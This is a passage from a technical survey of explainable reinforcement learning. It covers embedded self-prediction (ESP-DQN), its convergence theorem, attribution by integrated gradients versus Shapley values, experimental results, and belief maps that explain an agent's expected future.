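3. It moves the GVF network's predictions towards $F+\gamma\hat{Q}'_F(s',\hat{a})$, where the prime on $\hat{Q}'$ marks a target copy.
4. It moves the combining function's output towards $r+\beta\hat{Q}'(s',\hat{a})$, treating the predictions as fixed inputs.
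5. After every $K$ updates, it copies the current weights into the target networks.

If the stored step ended the episode, the targets in steps 3 and 4 are just $F$ and $r$.

As a numerical example of one update, suppose a new version of the delivery robot receives a reward of 15 for a delivery and loses 0.5 for each unit of battery it uses. Its features are battery use and a delivery indicator, which is 1 on the step when it delivers and 0 otherwise. Both discount factors are 0.9. The robot moves to a new corridor, using 2 units of battery, so its reward is −1 and its features are 2 and 0.

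In the new corridor, the target GVF network predicts 4 units of battery and 0.8 for delivery if the robot goes straight on, and 2 units and 0.5 if it turns off. Assume that the combining function has already learned the right weights, 15 and −0.5. Going straight on is then worth 15 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 4 = 10, and turning off is worth 6.5, so $\hat{a}$ is to go straight on. The targets for the original move are:

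- battery use: 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6
- delivery: 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- action value: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

Suppose the current GVF network predicts 5 and 0.8 for that move, which makes its action value 9.5. The GVF update raises the battery prediction towards 5.6 and lowers the delivery prediction towards 0.72. The combining function is also updated, because the action value is 1.5 above its target. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, its weights change from 15 and −0.5 to 14.988 and −0.575. The old weights were correct, and this update makes them slightly wrong because it adjusts them for an error that came from the GVF predictions. Later updates can undo this as the predictions improve.

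ESP-DQN uses the reward loss to change only the combining function, and trains each prediction toward its own target. If the action-value error could also change the GVF network, raising the battery prediction to 8 would remove the error, since 15 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 8 = 8. The action value would be right, but the explanation would be worse because the battery prediction would be far above its target of 5.6. The robot in section one acquired a false battery estimate this way, from training that corrected only the final value.

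Because the GVF network never learns from reward, it cannot adjust its output to include useful information that the designer left out. If the chosen features don't determine the action value, the combining function cannot recover the missing information.

### The predictions depend on the policy, and the policy on the predictions

A GVF is correct only for a particular policy, and an ESP agent derives its policy from its GVFs. If a change in the combining function gives turning off a higher value than going straight on, the battery target for the original move drops from 5.6 to 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the delivery target drops from 0.72 to 0.45. The predictions are inputs to the combining function, so the policy can change again as they move to the new targets.

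Reward decomposition has a milder form of this problem because, when values are stored in a table, its total still follows ordinary Q-learning. ESP has no such total. Lin and colleagues compare the GVF update to training a critic in an actor-critic method, where the critic also evaluates a changing policy. They rely on the target copies to keep the policy fixed long enough for the predictions to adjust to it.

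The paper proves that this works for ESP-Table, a version of the algorithm that stores its predictions and action values in tables. The GVF table has an entry for each state and action. The combining table cannot have an entry for every possible vector of predictions, so a hash function $h$ groups the vectors into a finite number of cells, for example by rounding each prediction, and the table stores one action value per cell.

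The theorem has four conditions. The usual ones for Q-learning, on exploration and learning rates, apply here too. The hash function must be locally consistent, which means that around any vector there is some small distance within which all other vectors fall into the same cell. The target interval $K$ must be long enough. The remaining condition, Bellman sufficiency, concerns what the features can express. Let $\hat{Q}_F^{+}$ be the predictions after one exact Bellman update under the current greedy policy, and let $B[\hat{Q}]$ be the action values after one exact Bellman update. The features and hash function are Bellman sufficient if, for any ESP model and any two state-action pairs,

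$$h\big(\hat{Q}_F^{+}(s,a)\big)=h\big(\hat{Q}_F^{+}(x,y)\big)\;\Rightarrow\; B[\hat{Q}](s,a)=B[\hat{Q}](x,y)$$

In other words, two actions may share a cell only if their updated action values are equal.

The proof considers each target interval separately. While the target tables stay fixed, the policy used to compute the targets is also fixed, and the predictions converge to one exact GVF update. Once they are close enough, local consistency keeps each prediction in its cell. By Bellman sufficiency, all updates to a given cell then have the same expected target, so the combining table also converges. Each interval therefore matches, to within some small error $\epsilon$, one step of value iteration, the classic procedure that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly.

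An older result limits the damage from such errors. In the long run, the greedy policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\epsilon$$

In a finite task, there is a smallest shortfall that a suboptimal policy can have. If the bound is below it, the policy must be optimal. The policy then stops changing, so the predictions converge to within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of their correct values. This requires a very small $\epsilon$, because the bound equals 180$\epsilon$ for $\beta=0.9$ and 19,800$\epsilon$ for $\beta=0.99$, the factor Lin and colleagues used in Lunar Lander. It is an open problem whether a stronger result holds for $K=1$, with no waiting between target updates.

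Some of the conditions have to be interpreted loosely. No grid with more than one cell is locally consistent everywhere, because a point on the edge of a cell always has neighbours in the next one. But the proof uses local consistency only at the vectors that the exact updates produce, so it is enough that none of these lies on an edge. The length of the interval is a harder problem, because when outcomes are random, the number of updates needed can vary from one interval to the next, and the proof doesn't show that a single finite $K$ is always enough.

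Bellman sufficiency is also stricter than it looks, because it has to hold for any ESP model, including one with a strange combining function. For example, the only feature could be the reward, and two actions could each give no immediate reward. One leads to a state with a prediction of 5, and the other leads with equal probability to a state with a prediction of 0 or 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, both updated predictions are 4.5. If the combining function returns its input unchanged, both updated action values are also 4.5. If it squares its input, they are 22.5 and 45, which violates the condition. A requirement limited to the models that arise in training would be easier to meet and seems to be enough for the proof.

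### When two situations share their predictions

Sufficiency can also fail for reasons that no sensible combining function would cure. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for reaching the door and nothing if its battery runs flat first. The battery holds 12 units, and the only feature is battery use. The bypass always uses 9 units. The aisle uses 6 when it is clear and all 12 when it is obstructed, which happens half the time, and then the robot never reaches the door. Ignoring discounting, the results are:

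| Route | Battery use | Predicted battery use | True action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | always 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Aisle | 6 or 12, equally likely | 9 | 5 |

Both predictions are exact, but the combining function must return the same number for both routes. If the two routes appear equally often in training, 7.5 minimises the squared error, and the robot has no reason to prefer the safe route. Adding an indicator for a flat battery solves the problem, because its predicted value is 0 for the bypass and 0.5 for the aisle.

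The general difficulty is that a GVF predicts an average, and a nonlinear function of an average usually differs from the average of that function. Mertens and colleagues point out that this difference can matter to people. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares how good the possible outcomes are, and the quality of the average outcome may be a poor guide to that. Sharing a vector does no harm when the values are equal. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two states that both have expected rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on, though only one of them can produce the sequence 0, 1, 1. An agent that maximises expected reward can treat these states alike.

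A GVF also counts only future amounts. Robots with 12 and 5 units of charge left may both need 6 to reach the door, but only the first will get there. A related problem arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where what the user wants may be a nonlinear function of several reward totals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) addresses this by adding the rewards received so far to the agent's state. That alone would not be enough for an ESP agent, because the combining function has no direct access to the state. The remaining charge has to affect one of the predictions, as it would with the flat-battery indicator.

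### What the theorem leaves open for neural networks

Lin and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that ESP-DQN is sound in principle, just as the convergence of tabular Q-learning supports DQN. They do not claim that it covers the networks they use. Correcting a network's output for one state also changes its output for many others, which does not happen in a table, so the predictions may not settle within an interval. The experiments also depart from the theorem in how they update the targets. The Tug of War agents copied their current weights into the target weights every 6,000 steps, but in Lunar Lander and the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, the target weights moved 0.05% of the way towards the current ones at every step, so those two tasks had no interval with a fixed target.

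The theory of the ordinary DQN is also still limited, according to Lu and Mo (2025) in *Approximation to Deep Q-Network by Stochastic Delay Differential Equations*. One of the stronger results is from Zhang and colleagues in 2023, who gave conditions for convergence with deep networks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these conditions. Under them, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps in the replay buffer, so storing four times as many steps halves the error. One condition is that some setting of the network's weights represents the true action values exactly.

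An ESP agent with accurate predictions could meet that condition only if the true action value were a function of the predicted vector, which is false for the robot with the single battery feature. Even then, the result covers training one network towards one kind of target and doesn't extend to a second network whose own targets shift with the policy. Evidence that ESP-DQN learns successfully and predicts accurately has to come from experiments.

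### How designers choose the features

For tasks that end, Lin and colleagues recommend two kinds of features, because rewards can come at the end or along the way. Terminal features describe how the episode finished, such as whether the craft in Lunar Lander landed safely. Pre-terminal features describe what happens before that, and the designer can usually take them from the state variables or from the quantities that go into the reward.

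For a variable with a few meaningful ranges, the feature can be an indicator that equals 1 whenever the variable is in a given range. Its GVF predicts the discounted time that the agent will spend in that range. In Cart Pole, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle have clear safe and dangerous ranges. For other continuous variables, the feature can be the change over one step. Its GVF predicts the total future change, with later changes counting for less. Lunar Lander's main agent does this for variables without natural boundaries, such as velocity and tilt.

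Twelve of Tug of War's 17 features track the damage that each of three types of soldier does to each of four bases. Another four indicate which base has the lowest health at the end, and the last indicates whether the game reached its 40-round limit. The larger agent has 131 features, which also cover money, surviving soldiers and the damage that each type of soldier does to every other type.

Because of discounting, a bar labelled "landing" reflects both the chance of landing and the delay before it. With a factor of 0.99, a landing that is certain but 50 steps away has a GVF of about 0.61, the same as a 61% chance of landing immediately. Discounting has little effect in Tug of War, where the factor is 0.9999 and a game has at most 40 decisions. The predictions for how the game will end are therefore close to ordinary probabilities, and the network's output layer makes those for mutually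 exclusive endings add up to 1.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that giving hand-made features to a deep network can be controversial, since such networks normally learn their own. But where people need an informative explanation, they expect its usefulness to outweigh the work of supplying the features. ESP-DQN needs the measured features only to compute training targets, which reduces that work. For example, a robot could train with a power meter attached and later predict its battery use from camera images alone, though the designer would still have to build and instrument the training setup.

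Newer tools may reduce the work of defining human-understandable quantities. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of a reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return each one separately. This automates naming reward components, but features that the reward leaves out must still come from elsewhere. Mathematical methods for selecting features are designed for a different purpose. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives the features that give the best expected performance across a range of tasks. In deterministic environments, these are eigenfunctions, patterns over the whole set of states that would rarely correspond to anything a person could name.

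The conflict between performance and meaning is clearest when the reward itself is the only feature. With equal discount factors, the reward's GVF is the action value, so the combining function only has to output it unchanged. Such an agent could learn as well as an ordinary DQN, but its explanation would be a single bar showing the difference between the two action values. Adding the reward to a longer list of features would also be risky, because the combining function could output the reward prediction alone. The agent's other predictions could then be accurate and readable but have no effect on its choices.

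## Explaining a choice with embedded self-prediction, and what the experiments showed

An ESP agent computes every action value from named predictions, but two actions can differ sharply in a prediction that has no effect on the combining function's output. An explanation therefore has to show how much each difference contributed to the choice. With reward components, this took only subtraction because the action value was their sum. A combining function can be any neural network, and for most networks there are several ways to divide the difference in action value among the predictions so that the contributions add up to the total.

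### When an explanation counts as sound

To explain why an agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, Lin and colleagues start from the difference between the two vectors of predictions, $\Delta=\hat{Q}_F(s,a)-\hat{Q}_F(s,b)$. An explanation adds a weight $W_i$ for each feature, and it is sound if

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)-\hat{Q}(s,b)=\sum_i W_i\,\Delta_i$$

Each product $W_i\Delta_i$ is one bar in a chart. Lin and colleagues describe a sound explanation as a certificate of the agent's preference, because the bars sum to a positive number exactly when the agent assigns the higher value to $a$.

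If the combining function is a weighted sum, its weights satisfy the equation. The delivery robot with weights of 15 for delivery and −0.5 for battery use valued going straight on at 10 and turning off at 6.5. Its predictions for going straight on were higher than those for turning off by 0.3 for delivery and 2 for battery use. The bars are therefore 15 × 0.3 = +4.5 and −0.5 × 2 = −1, which add up to the lead of 3.5.

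The definition also allows much worse explanations, because it is a single equation with as many unknown weights as there are features. A weight of 0 for delivery and 1.75 for battery use also gives 3.5, but that chart would show heavier battery use as the only reason for the choice. The quality of a sound explanation therefore depends on how its weights are chosen.

### Integrated gradients, with the rejected action as the baseline

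In a non-linear combining function, the effect of one prediction depends on the others, so no fixed set of weights works for every pair of actions. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. IG compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining, such as a black image for a photograph. For a contrastive question, the baseline is the vector of predictions for the rejected action.

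Let $X_a$ and $X_b$ be the predictions for the two actions, and let $g(\alpha)=\hat{C}(X_b+\alpha(X_a-X_b))$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input to the combining function moves in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the preferred action's, and $g$ goes from one action value to the other. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b+\alpha(X_a-X_b)\big)$$

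Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)-\hat{Q}(s,b)=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b+\alpha(X_a-X_b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

This is the soundness equation with $\theta_i$ as the weight. Each $\theta_i$ is the average slope of the combining function with respect to prediction $i$ along the line. If the combining function is a weighted sum, that slope is constant, so $\theta_i$ is just the weight on prediction $i$.

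As an invented example, let $C=x^2y$, with predictions $x=3$, $y=2$ for the preferred action and $x=1$, $y=1$ for the rejected one. The action values are 18 and 1, so the bars must add up to the difference, 17. Along the line, $x=1+2\alpha$ and $y=1+\alpha$.

- For $x$, the slope is $2xy$, and its average is $\int_0^1 2(1+2\alpha)(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha\approx 6.33$. Since $x$ differs by 2, its bar is 12.67.
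- For $y$, the slope is $x^2$, and its average is $\int_0^1 (1+2\alpha)^2\,d\alpha\approx 4.33$. Since $y$ differs by 1, its bar is 4.33.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Lin and colleagues use 30 steps, so their bars add up only approximately. In the example, where the bars should total 17, taking the slope at the end of each of 30 steps would give bars of 13.00 and 4.47, which total 17.47. Taking it in the middle of each step would give a total within 0.002 of 17.

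### Different reasons with the same total

The straight line is only one route between the two sets of predictions. Changing $x$ first raises the action value from 1 to 9, and changing $y$ then raises it to 18, so $x$ gets 8 and $y$ gets 9. In the opposite order, $y$ gets 1 and $x$ gets 16. Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing a cost among players, average these amounts over all orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the version with a fixed reference input Baseline Shapley.

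| Way of dividing the difference of 17 | Credit to $x$ | Credit to $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change $x$ first | 8 | 9 |
| Change $y$ first | 16 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 12 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.67 | 4.33 |

Every row is a sound explanation of the same choice. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derive formulas for functions of this kind. They show that the two methods agree when each input has a separate effect and for plain products such as $xy$, but differ when one factor is squared or when the function takes the larger of two inputs. The differences were not very large in their limited simulations.

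For some functions, IG and Shapley values divide the credit very differently. Suppose the action value is the smaller of two predictions, $C=\min(x,y)$, with $x=1$ and $y=3$ for the preferred action and both equal to 0 for the rejected one. Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG gives all the credit to $x$, while Shapley values give each prediction half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

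IG's credit can also change abruptly here. If $y$ is 2 and $x$ rises from 1.9 to 2.1, IG's credit for $x$ falls from 1.9 to 0 because $y$ is now the smaller prediction, even though raising $x$ can never lower this action value. Shapley values avoid such drops through a property called demand monotonicity, which *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists for Baseline Shapley but not for IG.

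The theoretical case for IG is that it is the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Shapley values also do this, by averaging over several paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every proof that singles out IG assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path.

The practical case for IG is stronger. With 17 predictions, computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the combining function on all 131,072 mixtures of the two vectors. With 131 predictions, there are too many mixtures to evaluate, so a program could only sample them. IG with 30 steps needs about 30 gradient calculations. IG also suits predictions that are probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. At every point on the line between two such sets of probabilities, the probabilities add up to 1, whereas changing them one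 at a time produces impossible mixtures, such as a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing.

Probabilities that add up to 1 cause another problem, which neither method solves. Suppose an agent predicts a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing for one move, and a 50% chance of each for another. If the combining function outputs the chance of winning, the chart has a bar of +0.1 for winning and nothing for losing. If it outputs 1 minus the chance of losing, the +0.1 bar is for losing instead. Two agents that differed only in this way would have the same predictions and action values in every state, but their explanations would give different reasons.

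Readers can also draw false conclusions from correct bars. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a moderately complex model behaves. In the $x^2y$ example, IG's weight for $x$ is 6.33, but the slope at the preferred action is 12, so using the weight to predict the effect of a small change in $x$ would give about half the true effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For an ESP agent, that could mean changing one prediction and recalculating the action value.

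Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain such limits in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that IG and a common version of SHAP both approximate a model with a linear one, but over different sets of inputs. No such approximation is faithful over every set. An ESP explanation uses the inputs on the line between two actions' predictions, so its weights describe that comparison and may not apply to another pair of actions.

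### Shortening the list of reasons

Charts with 17 bars are hard to read, especially when the number grows to 131. Because IG's bars add up as reward difference bars do, Lin and colleagues can shorten the charts with the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps the fewest positive bars that together outweigh all the negative ones.

The choice between IG and Shapley values can change which bars the MSX keeps. The earlier example shows this if it gains a third prediction, $z$, so that $C=x^2y-z$, where $z$ is 12.5 for the preferred action and 0 for the rejected one. The preferred action still leads, now by 4.5, and both methods give $z$ a bar of −12.5. IG gives $x$ a bar of 12.67, which outweighs $z$'s bar, so the MSX is $x$ alone. With Shapley values, the bar for $x$ is only 12, so the MSX must also include $y$.

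"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in reward decomposition. With reward components, an action with all the disadvantages but only the advantages listed in the MSX would still win. In this example, an action with the higher $x$ and $z$ but with $y$ still at 1 would have a value of 9 − 12.5 = −3.5, below the rejected action's 1. The advantage in $x$ was large enough only because $y$ was higher too. The MSX summarises how IG divides the difference in value, but the predictions it lists might not have been enough on their own for the action to be chosen.

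### Learning performance in three tasks

Lin and colleagues tested ESP-DQN on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War, which they built in the strategy game StarCraft II. Before each 30-second wave of Tug of War, players buy buildings that produce three types of soldier. Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. An agent may have thousands of possible purchases. The agent trained against one fixed, reasonably strong opponent that had learned by self-play.

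The experiments compared ESP-DQN with two ordinary agents. DQN-full had the same two networks as ESP-DQN, joined by a vector of the same size, but it learned only from reward, so the numbers in the vector had no assigned meaning. Vanilla DQN had only the combining network, which took the game state directly as input. Each agent was trained from scratch ten times with different random seeds.

In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, all the agents were statistically indistinguishable near the end of training and peaked after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the ordinary ones or better. The 17-feature agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and was more stable than the 131-feature agent. DQN-full consistently failed to learn with a vector of 17 numbers. It did learn with 131, but more slowly than ESP-DQN.

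DQN-full probably struggled to learn what its 17 numbers should represent because its only guidance was a win or a loss at the end of the game. ESP-DQN receives a separate target for every number at every step. Lin and colleagues suggest that DQN-full failed because 17 numbers form an extreme bottleneck, but ESP-DQN has the same bottleneck, so the bottleneck's size can't be the whole explanation.

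The comparison is also less even than it looks, because neither ordinary agent received the measured features. Testing a DQN that learned to predict the same features as a side task would have shown whether the advantage came from the extra training signal or from computing action values through the predictions. The Tug of War win rates are fairly coarse, since each evaluation used 10 games, compared with 100 episodes in the other two tasks. Still, the results are good evidence that these three tasks can be learned through named predictions without losing performance.

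### Checking the predictions by simulation

Lin and colleagues checked label accuracy at various points in training, using test states that the agent's current policy had reached. They treated the average of simulated runs (a Monte Carlo estimate) as the correct answer for each available action.

The mean squared error was small in all three tasks by the end of training. In Lunar Lander and Tug of War, it fell throughout. In Cart Pole, it first rose sharply. An untrained agent always fails quickly, so its future is easy to predict. Once the agent could keep the pole up for longer, its future became harder to predict, and the error fell only as the network learned.

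Individual predictions can be bad even when the average error is low. In one state, the 131-feature agent predicted negative numbers of surviving soldiers. Lin and colleagues suggest an output function that cannot go below zero, which would remove the impossible values but not necessarily make the predictions accurate. The test states also came from the agent's own play, so they provide little evidence about its accuracy in situations it rarely reaches.

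### Explanations that matched expectations

In one Lunar Lander state, the craft is falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent fires its main engine. The left engine would make the rotation worse. Velocity and landing contribute most to the preference for the main engine over the left one, and landing alone forms the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). Velocity alone is enough to explain why the agent prefers the main engine to doing nothing. The right engine has almost the same action value as the main engine, whose small lead comes mostly from distance and the right leg's landing. Lin and colleagues call this explanation more arbitrary, though still in line with intuition.

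Some bars are harder to interpret. In another state, the craft has one leg on the ground and would land safely whatever the agent did. The agent fires its left engine, and the landing bar counts against this choice compared with doing nothing. The bar shows the size and direction of the contribution but not the reason for it. Lin and colleagues can only suggest that the bar may be arbitrary, or that the agent may miss some of the reward for moving closer to the centre of the pad by landing sooner.

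A Tug of War example shows why the contribution matters more than the difference between predictions. Enemy Immortals threaten the bottom lane, and the 131-feature agent buys eight Marine buildings instead of five Baneling buildings. The purchase raises the predicted number of Marines, but the bar showing that prediction's contribution is close to zero. The main entry in the MSX is the damage that enemy Immortals will do to the agent's bottom base. A reader who compared only the predictions might have thought the larger number of Marines was a reason for the choice.

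### Explanations that exposed flaws

In one Cart Pole state, the cart was near the right edge of the track and moving right, with the pole almost vertical. The agent pushed left, mainly because the cart was close to the edge, according to the explanation. Lin and colleagues then multiplied every number in the state by −1, which put the cart near the left edge and moving left. In this mirror image the agent should have pushed right, but it still pushed left, and the reason in the MSX was keeping the pole's angle under control.

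They conclude that the agent gave too much weight to the angle and had not learned the importance of the left boundary, presumably because it had rarely been in such states. The wrong action alone shows that there is a fault, since the task is symmetrical. The explanation helps locate the fault, but a small boundary bar has two possible causes. The GVF network may have failed to predict that the cart would leave the track, or the combining function may have given an accurate prediction too little weight. An ESP explanation contains both the difference in predictions and its weight, so a developer could investigate by comparing the predictions with simulated runs.

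The 17-feature Tug of War agent showed another flaw when it played an opponent it had not trained against. A large enemy force was attacking its bottom base, and the agent had 1,500 units of money, which Lin and colleagues considered enough for a defence. It bought only one Baneling building for the bottom lane and lost when the enemy destroyed the base.

Lin and colleagues compared this purchase with buying two Marine buildings and four Baneling buildings in the same lane. The largest bar in favour of the smaller purchase represented the damage that the agent's Banelings were predicted to do in the top lane. The researchers interpreted this as a plan to save money for more Banelings there. Other bars correctly favoured the larger purchase because it would protect the bottom base, but the agent's optimistic predictions for the top lane outweighed them. This probably happened because the training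 opponent had never beaten the agent by attacking the bottom lane.

The agent lost another game to an unfamiliar opponent with the lanes reversed. Its top base had about 35% of its health left, but it bought Banelings for the bottom lane, where the damage it expected to do outweighed the damage it expected to suffer at the top. Two losses with the same pattern are stronger evidence of a systematic fault than one would be. Lin and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents, but they do not report doing so or replaying either position with the purchase they thought better.

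An explanation can be sound even when the predictions behind it are poor, as with the delivery robot's false battery estimate. A GVF learned against one opponent reflects that opponent's habits, and the simulations that confirmed its accuracy do not cover an opponent with different habits.

The bars show one way to calculate an action value, and there may be others. Two of the agent's 17 predictions, the chances that each enemy base will finish with the lowest health, add up to its chance of winning. Since discounting hardly matters in this game, a combining function could compute nearly the right action value from those two and ignore the other 15. In both lost games, however, damage predictions dominated the explanations. Another agent could therefore win just as often with different explanations for its choices.

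Lin and colleagues chose all these examples themselves and judged them by their own knowledge of the tasks, one of which they had designed. They treated agreement with their intuition as support for the agent's reasoning and disagreement as the discovery of a flaw, so no example could have counted against the explanations. The examples show that an ESP explanation can be short, refer to familiar things and direct a developer to a fault, but not how often this happens or whether someone else would have found the fault. Lin and colleagues left user studies to future work.

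### Later work on the method

The paper appeared in October 2020, and the International Conference on Learning Representations selected it for an oral presentation in 2021. Its supplementary material includes the code and trained agents for all three tasks, which gives other groups much of what they need to repeat the experiments. A limited search of work up to 2026 found citations, including one in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), but no independent replication, later system built on ESP or direct criticism. The evidence for ESP's performance therefore still comes from the group that designed it.

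Some later work in reinforcement learning uses Shapley values to divide credit among features of the present state. Beechey and colleagues do this, and so does *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which, like ESP, contrasts the best action with alternatives. For the delivery robot, such methods could credit a wet floor or a nearby obstacle, whereas an ESP explanation would credit the battery use or the delivery that the robot predicts. Having to choose those predictions in advance may be one reason ESP has not spread.

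## Dividing the action value by future state and by time, 2020 to 2025

With ESP, a designer has to choose the features that explanations will mention, but every task already has states and time steps. Some researchers have therefore split the action value according to which states the agent is expected to reach, or when its rewards are expected to arrive. Both approaches work even for a task with only one kind of reward.

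### Different futures with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an action by the events the agent intended it to cause. Their value ambiguity theorem states that no one can work out those events from a trained agent's action values in any task with more than one optimal policy.

The proof is a small example. An agent moves from a start state to either an upper or a lower state, with no reward for the move. In the upper state, action $a_0$ earns 2 and action $a_1$ earns 1. In the lower state, the rewards are swapped. Without discounting, the start state and both first moves have a value of 2, so the value cannot be used to tell which path the agent expects to take. For the same reason, a program that learned from many earlier agents could not predict a new agent's future just by finding agents with similar values.

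Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can produce explanations of this kind, but the example does not prove a claim that strong. Someone with the full table of values and a copy of the environment could follow the greedy policy step by step, leaving only the tie at the start unresolved.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses a simulator in this way. Its program draws several actions from the agent's policy, simulates the state after each distinct action, and repeats this from those states to build a tree of possible futures. In a traffic-light task, the most frequently drawn branch shows what the agent will probably do, and the second most frequent provides a contrast. If an agent has only action values, the program converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher values higher probabilities. The delivery robot's values of 8 and 7.56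 would become about 61% for the bypass and 39% for the aisle, though its greedy policy never takes the aisle.

A trained agent's network may also contain information about the future that its values leave out. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear classifiers on the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board, and changing the activations could steer the agent. The theorem does not rule this out because it concerns only values.

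### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' own solution is to record the expected future during training. Their belief map $H(s,a)$ has one entry for every state-action pair in the task. The entry estimates how many times, with discounting, the agent will visit that pair if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Each entry is therefore a GVF whose feature is 1 on a visit to that pair and 0 otherwise. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the same step also updates the map:

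$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^{+})-H(s,a)\big),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The next action $a^{+}$ is the one Q-learning uses in its target.

A map is consistent with an action value if multiplying each entry by the reward for its state-action pair and adding up the results gives the action value. Yau and colleagues prove that if both tables start at zero, which makes them consistent, they stay consistent after every update. This is because each update moves the value and the map by the same fraction towards targets that are themselves consistent. The proof assumes that each state-action pair always earns the same reward. In blackjack, where the reward also depends on the dealer's cards, they met this condition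 by adding separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

The two-step example shows that a map can be consistent with the action value before it is an accurate forecast. Suppose the agent takes the upper path, the learning rate is 0.5, and the last step is updated first. Its value rises from 0 to 1, halfway to the reward of 2, and its entry in its own map rises from 0 to 0.5. The value of the first step then rises to 0.5, halfway to 1, and its map now has 0.5 for the first step and 0.25 for the last. Multiplying these entries by their rewards of 0 and 2 gives 0.5, which matches the action value. But the agent is certain to take the last step, so the correct entry for that step is 1, not 0.25. The map shows how much of the future has entered the action value so far.

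This difference is useful for finding faults. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it learned to stop drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated how often it would go bust after drawing. Simulating the agent's play would show what happens after it draws, not what it had learned to expect.

In their taxi task, the agent drives a taxi around obstacles on a grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Yau and colleagues draw the belief map on the grid, with one colour for squares the agent expects to cross empty and another for squares it expects to cross with the passenger. Early in the trip, the map shows several possible routes overlapping, including the way out and the way back. As the trip continues, the routes narrow to the shortest path to the destination.

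Subtracting the maps for two actions gives a contrastive explanation. In one state, the best and second-best actions led to two different but equally good routes, a case of value ambiguity in a trained agent. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck. These difference maps show where the two futures differ, but not how much each difference is worth. A sound explanation would require multiplying each difference in visits by the reward for that visit.

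The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Yau and colleagues train a second network to produce the belief map, and since both networks start with random weights, the proof fails at its first step. Making both networks output zero at the start wouldn't fix this, because an update to one state also changes a network's output for other states, and the two networks would change differently. In tables, a random start matters less because the map still converges to the correct visit counts. The deep taxi agent's contrastive maps were similar to those from the table but noticeably fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that an incorrect map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and then to make harmful corrections or blame the wrong party for an accident.

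Belief maps also grow quickly. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of action values has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has 9 million. For Cart Pole, whose continuous state is divided into 162 cells, the DQN has 2 outputs and the belief network has 648. Yau and colleagues suggest replacing the states with a small set of human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess. That would make the map much smaller, but someone would have to choose the concepts, as with ESP.

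The agent learns the belief map in parallel with its action values but chooses actions using only the action values, so overwriting a map entry would not change its next action. With a table that started at zero, the agent could instead calculate its action values from the map and would make the same choices.

### An action value for each coming step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, object that nobody had shown division by state to work in complex environments. They divide the action value by time instead. In their example, a drone can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down has an action value of 3.52 and going up has 3.26. The two numbers are close, but the futures behind them are very different:

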